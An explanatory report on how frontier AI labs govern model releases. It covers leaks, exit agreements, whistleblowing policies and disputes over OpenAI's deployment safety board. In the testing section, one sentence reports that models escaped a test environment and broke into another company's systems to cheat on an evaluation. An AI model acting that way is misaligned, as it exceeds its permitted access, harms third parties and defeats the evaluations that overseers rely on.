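# Leaked and reported internal debates at frontier AI labs, and what they show about how the labs are governed

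## What counts as a leak, and how does a lab decide on a release?

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each lab decides for itself, mostly in private, when to release a new model outside the company, and then publishes selected test results. Much of what the public knows about the disagreements behind those decisions comes from leaked messages, unnamed staff, former employees and lawsuit exhibits. Since 2022, such accounts have described disputed safety reviews, the dismissal and return of a chief executive, and models that no outsider has used.

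An internal exchange at OpenAI about a model release became public in May 2026, when jurors in a federal court in Oakland, California, watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, was suing the company for becoming a for-profit business. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports Murati's account that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her that, according to the legal department, a new model could skip the deployment safety board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed models before release. Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that the two men's accounts "were not the same thing". When a lawyer asked whether she believed that Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison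 Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

This is one participant's account, and it became public only because of a lawsuit. To judge it, a reader needs to know how the information came out, what a safety panel does, and who can overrule whom inside a lab.

### Six kinds of disclosure

Strictly, a leak is a disclosure of internal information without the company's permission. Newspapers use the word more loosely, and it can cover at least six kinds of disclosure, which differ most in who chose what to disclose.

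A leaked document is a text that an insider passes on as it was written. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a memo in which a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. The leaker chose which document to share. Readers could study the memo's exact wording but could not see what the researcher's colleagues wrote back.

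A sourced report gives the reader less to check, since a journalist retells what insiders said. Both the insiders and the journalist choose what to include. In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter warning of an AI breakthrough shortly before the board dismissed Altman. The Verge then quoted another unnamed person saying the board had never received such a letter. Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, still cited the Reuters story in a letter to Altman.

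A whistleblower raises a concern, choosing what to disclose and whether to take it to a regulator, a board or the public. The same letter cites a *New York Times* article of June 2024 on OpenAI insiders who warned of a "reckless" race for dominance. Whistleblowers who give their names are easier to question and to punish than anonymous sources. The risk to people who speak up is in dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust", while the researchers said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

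In lawsuits, by contrast, people outside the company decide what becomes public. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the opposing lawyers demand material and a judge settles disputes about it. The lawyers then pick what the jury sees. The Musk trial produced texts between Altman and Murati from the days in 2023 when Altman was out of his job. In an exchange that neither wrote for an audience, Altman asked whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and Murati replied "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Witnesses also testify under oath and risk a perjury charge if they lie, but they answer only the questions that lawyers think to ask.

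In an accidental exposure, nobody decides to release the material. The security firm Wiz reported in September 2023 that Microsoft's AI researchers, while sharing training data online, had also exposed more than 30,000 internal chat messages.

The last kind is an authorised disclosure, which is not a leak but can look like one in the news. A company may authorise an executive to describe an internal decision to the press, and it then controls what the executive says. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model named Astra, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised, as Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. The explanation gives outsiders some real information about how OpenAI makes decisions, but OpenAI chose what to disclose.

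A single claim can fall under several of these kinds over time. Murati's doubts about Altman first became public through journalists. Fortune (2025), for example, relayed reports that she and Ilya Sutskever, another senior figure at OpenAI, had questioned whether Altman was fit for the role. A year later, she described her doubts under oath.

### From training to release

Labs name the stages differently and sometimes reorder them, but most releases follow roughly the same path. The first stage is training, in which engineers run huge amounts of text, code and other data through a model for weeks or months. Outsiders see none of this and often do not know the model exists.

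The lab then tests the model. Some tests measure capability, such as how well the model writes software. Others check whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computers, or whether it deceives its users. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that a lab cannot simply predict the results, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly as models grow and developers may fail to notice them. A few outside evaluators also test models at this stage, with whatever access the lab grants. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, commissioned the research organisation METR to evaluate GPT-4 and Claude models. Harm can also occur during testing, well before any decision on a release. In July 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face,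 another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation.

A safety panel reviews the results next. OpenAI has had three bodies with confusingly similar names:

- The deployment safety board, from Murati's testimony, was the joint panel with Microsoft.
- The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff. In a May 2024 statement that Warren and Trahan quote, OpenAI said that this group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations before deployment.
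- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of directors. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, weeks after dissolving a team that worked on AI safety, and Altman himself was to lead it, as Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees by dismantling the old one*. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, became its chair.

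The staff panel advises the executives, who make the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Under Anthropic's October 2024 framework, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision together and had to share it with the board before going ahead. The executives can release the model, add safeguards, restrict who may use it, delay it or, as with Astra, hold it back. Outsiders normally see neither the panel's advice nor the executives' reasons for following or rejecting it.

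A lab's board of directors is not consistently involved in release decisions. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and oversee the company's risks, but they do not usually vote on each model, and they depend on management to tell them what is coming. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified at the Musk trial that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. Still, management's failure to inform the board is a familiar problem in corporate governance.

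Schuett describes how large companies usually divide responsibility for risk. One group of employees builds the product and is responsible for its risks. A second group supports the first, but also monitors and challenges it. A third group, the internal auditors, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board on whether the other two are working. Most listed companies have some version of this arrangement. Frontier labs did not appear to follow such practices when Schuett wrote, and Schuett proposes internal audit as a way to give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and whistleblowers a place to report concerns. Schuett concedes that senior managers can capture an audit team, which would leave the board no better informed.

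Finally, the lab releases the model and publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. For most outsiders, the card is the first direct evidence of what happened before the release. It can be long and technical, and it sometimes includes results that embarrass the lab. But the lab's own staff write it after the decision, and it does not normally record who argued against the release or how close the decision was.

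### Release and internal deployment

A lab can use a model without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Employees may use such a model to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The internal version may have fewer safeguards than the one customers eventually get, and wider permissions inside the company's systems.

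When a lab announces that it will not release a model, its employees may still go on using it. Most of the steps above lead up to a release, so a model kept inside the lab may never get a public system card. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies could use internal models with little scrutiny, but noted that there was no public evidence either way. They also expected companies to keep their most capable models internal for more of the time they are in use, perhaps all of it, partly because secrecy helps a lab stay ahead of its competitors.

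### Who governs the labs

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the company the Foundation controls has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation holds a 26% stake, but *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) explains that a special "Class N" share would let it control the company's board even after selling that stake. Bracy is a critic of the restructuring and wants the US securities regulator to examine the arrangement. OpenAI confidentially filed with that regulator for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork as it inches closer to stock market debut* (Wheatley,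 2026).

On paper, the Foundation can stop a release through the Safety and Security Committee, under conditions that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025. The conditions also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. Overlap between the two boards weakens these safeguards. The same people fill most seats on both, as the critical campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* points out. California's attorney general had required the Foundation to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board, and in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher. That brought the number of such directors to two out of eleven.

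Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Investors can buy only one of its five classes of common stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Outside shareholders therefore have little formal say, though the company still needs their money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that the company will ask investors for patience while it spends billions of dollars.

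It is harder to establish how much the trust can do in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the position shortly before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant, so its appointees were three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees choose their own successors. The trust's governing agreement was not public, so loops could only presume that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

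Google and Meta have no comparable body. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, and Meta develops its models in-house. The founders of both companies hold shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held a narrow majority of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of Meta's. A decision about a model goes up the same chain of managers as a decision about any other product, and no trust or nonprofit has a separate right to block a release.

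Such a right can fail when somebody uses it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Stokel-Walker recalls that Altman was back four days later, and that most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

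## How do labs keep staff quiet, and why do some speak?

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they told the public only that he was "not consistently candid" with them. Over the next six months, several of the company's safety researchers left, and most said little about why. Part of the reason they said so little became public in May 2024, when a journalist obtained the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff.

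Technology companies routinely ask employees to sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal private business information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it reveals no secret, so a former employee can break one just by saying that a lab takes too many risks. Labs also pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar stakes in the company. Equity "vests" once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and employees normally assume it is then theirs to keep.

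### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported for the news site Vox on 17 May that OpenAI had made departing employees' vested equity depend on their silence. People who signed the exit papers promised never to criticise OpenAI and could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and said publicly that doing so had cost him a large sum.

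OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not cancel it if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. Altman acknowledged the next day that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He apologised and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told employees in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

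On 22 May Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the holding company that managed employees' equity. These documents contained the same 60-day condition and allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

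Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that Altman knew about the clauses, but his signature does not prove that he read them, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked about the apparent contradiction. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, went further in a 2025 court declaration, writing that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Even by Altman's own account, he did not know that terms he had signed let the company punish former staff.

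Emails obtained by Vox show how OpenAI pressured departing staff to sign exit agreements. In two cases, leavers had seven days to sign. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a company representative warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". When another former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat, saying that anyone who did not sign would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales of equity that the company arranged. Because OpenAI was private, staff could usually sell their equity only at these sales, so the former employee would have kept the equity but might have been unable to sell it.

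OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled any equity may well be true, even though Kokotajlo left believing he had given his up. A threat to cancel equity can pressure staff who believe it, even if the company never carries it out.

OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May. In a memo seen by CNBC (2024), it told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce their non-disparagement agreements, except for mutual ones, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

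Outsiders could not easily check how many people this freed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was a majority of past employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay on an online forum, pointed out that OpenAI had silenced hundreds of people and that few had publicly confirmed their release. Anyone still under the agreement could not have said so, but the small number of confirmations is weak evidence that the others were still under it, since people who are free to talk may not want to.

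Anthropic had also used confidential non-disparagement agreements, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity. He did not deny that some signers had been required to keep their agreements secret, and he said that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

### The open letter and the complaint to the regulator

OpenAI's retreat left the ordinary confidentiality agreements in place. On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter about them. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the labs to account while governments did not oversee them effectively. Legal protections for whistleblowers mostly covered reports of illegal acts, they wrote, and many of the risks that worried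 them broke no law. They asked the labs to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through their vested pay.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture in which staff can also raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
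4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide alone that the internal process had failed. The signatories tried to limit it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. They did not say who would judge whether the process was adequate.

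Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two of the seven who had left. The other five former OpenAI employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Both Google DeepMind signatories also gave their names: Ramana Kumar, who had left, and Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic and was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. Prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that staff already had an anonymous hotline.

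The signatories did not describe any specific incidents, and *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, questioned the omission. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the vagueness, but readers still could not tell how serious the underlying events were.

A month later, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024). The SEC regulates how companies treat investors and protects people who report violations to it. One whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the contracts sent the message that "we don't want … employees talking to federal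 regulators", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make legally protected disclosures.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then asked Altman how many requests to disclose information to federal authorities OpenAI had received from employees since 2023, and whether it had permitted each disclosure. If staff had to ask first, the company would learn of a complaint before the regulator did. In a letter to other senators that summer, Kwon pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases, NDTV reported.

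### Leak hunts and dismissals

A lab can also dismiss staff, leaving outsiders to work out whether it is punishing a leak or a complaint. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its long-term safety team, for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his version on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and he shared it with some of the directors after a serious security incident. He said managers were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and that he received a formal warning. The alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures. He had removed what he considered sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI. He said the company told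 him the memo was a major reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

Both sides agree that he shared a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed him. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar drafts, but outsiders don't have that information. They have much the same problem in judging why OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in October 2026.

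Meta has been more open about looking for leakers. In February 2025 a spokesperson told The Verge that the company had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information after an investigation, and that it expected to dismiss more. The investigation covered the whole company rather than AI safety staff in particular. The same month Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, resigned over a post ranking the unreleased Grok 3 model against its competitors. He said xAI had told him to delete the post or lose his job.

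Labs also try to prevent leaks by limiting what each employee can see. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security and that staff on some projects could discuss them only with colleagues who had been given access. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees receive the full version of each report on its models' risks, and other staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic notes that employees who see the full text can object if the public version is misleading. Restricting access to a project reduces the number of people who can notice a problem and makes it easier to identify whoever reports one.

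### The companies' reasons for secrecy

The labs have real secrets to protect. A competitor that learned how a lab trains its models could save years of work, and foreign governments want the same information. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China. OpenAI (2026), in the post that accompanied its current reporting policy, distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and cited national security as a reason to forbid revealing them. Some information is also dangerous in itself. A detailed account of how a model helped testers make progress towards a biological weapon could also help an attacker, and Anthropic lists public safety among its grounds for redacting risk reports.

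Another argument for privacy is that people debate more freely when they do not expect their words to be published. If they fear leaks, they may put fewer doubts in writing. Ilya Sutskever, for instance, sent a critical memo to OpenAI's directors by disappearing message because he feared that it would leak.

These are good reasons for confidentiality agreements and for dismissing a person who sells or publishes technical secrets, but they do not justify a lifelong ban on criticism, which protects the company's reputation even when no secret is involved. OpenAI in effect conceded this when it dropped the ban and kept its confidentiality rules. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

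### What staff may report, and to whom

OpenAI published its first reporting policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. The new policy (OpenAI, 2026) lets staff raise an "AI safety concern" about, for example, a breach of the company's safety framework, a gap in its launch process or a weak safeguard. They can report it to a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous hotline. The compliance team may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

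OpenAI says the review aims to determine whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and that it is not a formal investigation. The review may therefore not address the concerns of an employee who thinks those people weighed the risk badly.

Staff may also report to an outside authority, such as the SEC, Congress or California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. But OpenAI lists "media leaks" as misconduct that colleagues should report. It does, however, tell employees in the European Union that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

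The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders, judged this the most comprehensive policy at any frontier lab, but its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) identified serious gaps. OpenAI does not explain how independent the compliance team is from executives, offers no appeal, and does not make clear whether an employee could enforce its promises in court.

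Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, as AIWI noted, and the company handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. For framework breaches, its commitments are fairly specific. Staff can report anonymously, the board gets quarterly updates, and if a report concerns the executive in charge of the framework, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic also promises that non-disparagement clauses will not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses exist.

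Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, although xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had one (*Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). AIWI campaigned for all the labs to publish theirs, and The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

A lab with a decent policy can still treat its critics harshly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found Meta's policy reasonable but criticised the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In the best-known case, Meta obtained an arbitration order in March 2025 that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir critical of the company. Meta called the book's claims outdated or false.

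### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. A worried employee at a lab can argue inside, resign quietly, or speak to a regulator or the public, either before or after leaving.

Employees who argue internally stay close to the decision and to the information. But Hirschman warned that an organisation can get used to its dissenters, letting them object but discounting their objections as predictable. Complaining internally also carries personal risks. AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That share may be high only because most people try internal reporting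 first, so it does not show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting.

Resignation is safer for the employee but conveys little if nobody knows the reason. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, at first announced only "I resigned". Three days later he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which made his departure a public warning. Exit has another drawback, which Hirschman saw in his own examples. The people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and those who remain are less likely to complain. An employee who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe would also still be exposed to it after changing jobs.

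Threatening to leave can be more effective than leaving, particularly when many people do it together, as when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned. Platformer observed that they were defending a company whose success could make their equity worth millions. A safety researcher who objects to a release usually has fewer allies and may have to risk their own equity.

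## Were OpenAI's safety reviews bypassed?

Daniel Kokotajlo was free to criticise OpenAI because he had refused to sign its exit papers. In June 2024 he told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased OpenAI model on the public in India without approval from the deployment safety board, the two companies' joint review panel. Two more disputes about the safety board have since emerged through journalism and a lawsuit. In December 2022 Sam Altman allegedly assured OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved features when it had not. In 2023 he allegedly told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that a new model did not need the safety board's approval.

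As far as anyone has shown, only the test in India gave users access to a model before the safety board had reviewed it. The other two disputes are mainly about whether Altman told his colleagues the truth.

### How the deployment safety board worked

Both companies described the safety board in October 2023, in statements for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had set up the joint process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. For each review, staff documented in detail which risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

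According to OpenAI (2023), the safety board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above the threshold. Formally, neither company could release such a model without the board's consent. The board had no say over whether to train a model. When they described the board, the companies did not name its members, explain how they voted, publish the thresholds or say what would happen if someone skipped a review. Both companies expected the process to change.

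The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which relied largely on Altman and his staff to learn what the safety board had decided. Kokotajlo told Roose (2024), the *New York Times* reporter, that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

### The GPT-4 features

The fullest account of the December 2022 meeting comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people for an article on Altman in *The New Yorker* (April 2026). They report that Altman told the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4, OpenAI's forthcoming model. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy expert, asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One would let users fine-tune the model, or train it further for a specific task, which can also weaken its built-in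 safeguards. The other would deploy GPT-4 as a personal assistant.

Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, had told much the same story a year earlier in a book about OpenAI. In Hagey's version, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises, Altman said that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, but Toner found that it had approved only one. That leaves two unapproved enhancements, which matches the two features that *The New Yorker* describes. But the journalists may have spoken to some of the same people, so the two accounts may not be independent. Readers also have only the journalists' descriptions of what Toner found in the records.

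The directors already had reason to ask for paperwork because OpenAI had released ChatGPT unannounced a few weeks earlier. Toner later said they had learned about the release on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

*The New Yorker* prints Altman's denials on many other points, but not on this one. He may have made an honest mistake, for instance by repeating what a subordinate had told him or by taking a favourable discussion for a formal approval. That explanation is harder to accept because the error concerned the features most likely to cause trouble in a review.

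OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, so the safety board still had time to examine both features. If the account is right, Altman misinformed the people who were supposed to supervise him, but that does not show that OpenAI released anything without a review.

### The test in India

The directors heard about India at the same meeting. *The New Yorker* reports that as Tasha McCauley, another director, was leaving, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

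The public learned of the test eighteen months later, from Kokotajlo. He told Roose that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the safety board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the new version more widely. Much of this was second-hand, and Kokotajlo presented it that way.

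Microsoft at first denied it. A spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and the copy of the article on the NZ Herald's website still includes that denial. After the *New York Times* published the story, Shaw reversed himself. "After more research, we found that Bing did run a small flight", he wrote, using the industry's word for a trial on a limited group of users. The trial had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Shaw confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said the board had approved them later.

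Platformer had already reported Microsoft's false denial and described the Bing story as Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint." A reader who saw only that early coverage would have concluded that his one checkable claim was disputed at best.

Later accounts disagree on what Microsoft tested. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* identified it as the unreleased GPT-4, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* identifies it the same way. *The New Yorker* calls it an early version of ChatGPT, but was probably using the name loosely for a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, since ChatGPT was a separate OpenAI product that first ran on an older model. Microsoft's second statement is the best evidence, because the company could check its own records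 and was admitting something embarrassing that it had just denied. The most accurate description is therefore a small trial of Bing in which an early version of GPT-4 produced some of the results.

It is less clear what Altman did wrong. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. Shaw's statement does not support that, since Microsoft ran the test and Shaw said nothing about Altman approving it. *The New Yorker* and the *Wall Street Journal* both report that Altman did not tell the directors about the test afterwards. That complaint is better supported, though it assumes that he knew about the test by the time of the meeting. TechCrunch counts the episode among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss him in November 2023. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told *The New Yorker* about the missing review: "It just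 was kind of completely ignored."

In statements to the British government, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned valuable lessons" from the safety board's review of GPT-4, and Microsoft cited the same review as an example of the process in use. Neither company mentioned, in describing the review, that Microsoft had already tried an early version of the model on members of the public.

### The GPT-4 Turbo dispute

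In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4. Altman apparently told Murati that the model did not need safety approval, and cited Jason Kwon, the general counsel. When Murati asked Kwon on Slack, he replied, according to *The New Yorker*, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression".

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, included the exchange in the memos about Altman that he sent to other directors that autumn. The *Wall Street Journal* described it in 2025, *The New Yorker* quoted it in April 2026 after reviewing the memos, and Murati told the jury in the Musk trial about it that May. These are not separate confirmations, because Murati had supplied Sutskever with material for the memos, including screenshots from her Slack account. Kwon's reply is the most independent evidence, because he wrote it at the time, in private, about his own legal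 advice, and he is still an OpenAI executive.

In Murati's recorded testimony, the lawyer asked whether, "as you understand it", Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "no". News reports of the testimony refer only to a new GPT model, but the details match the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that, after checking with Kwon, Murati made sure, to be safe, that the model went through the safety board after all.

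Murati's answer is strong evidence that Altman's statement was false. It is weaker evidence that he lied, since the lawyer asked about her understanding, and she could not know what Altman believed. Kwon's word "impression" is also consistent with a mistake, as Altman might have misread an earlier conversation or heard something similar from another lawyer. But Murati did not think this was an isolated case. When lawyers asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always", as Harrison Dupré reports. She also said that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times.

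Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a reason to damage OpenAI. But she also criticised the directors for dismissing Altman, testifying that their decision had left OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", meaning that he had made a difficult job harder. She did not accuse him of releasing a dangerous model.

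The courtroom setting affected what the jury learned. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. For that purpose, the contradiction between Altman and Kwon mattered more than what the safety board found when it reviewed the model.

An OpenAI representative told *The New Yorker* that the matter was "not a big deal", which disputes its importance without denying that it happened. Responding to criticism of him in general, Altman told the magazine that he had tended "to be too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. A manager who avoids conflict might well tell a colleague that a tiresome review is unnecessary, but Altman did not offer this as an explanation for the GPT-4 Turbo exchange.

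Before Murati testified, Mowshowitz wrote that it was "not crazy" to skip the review but "highly unacceptable" to misstate the lawyer's opinion. Her testimony showed that the review took place, so whether skipping it was acceptable is no longer at issue, but it strengthened the charge that the lawyer's opinion was misstated.

### A bypass, a mistake or an unfinished rule?

A company bypasses a safety review when the people responsible know a rule requires one and go ahead without it. If they did not know the rule applied, they made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one. If the company had not yet decided what the rule covered, it is hard to say anybody broke it.

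The test in India comes closest to a bypass, because Microsoft has admitted that the review came late. OpenAI called GPT-4 "the first eligible deployment" under the safety board's rules. If the early version used in India was eligible too, the first public use of a model that needed approval went ahead without that approval.

Microsoft has some possible defences. The early version may have fallen below the capability threshold, which remains secret, and the companies may not have settled whether a small trial counted as a deployment. Although Microsoft dated the joint process to 2021, Shaw said that a "predecessor to the safety board" had approved the Bing launch in early 2023, which suggests that the arrangements were still changing. Microsoft's published wording requires a review before a model's first release. That would seem to cover any trial on real users, but the wording dates from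 about a year after the test.

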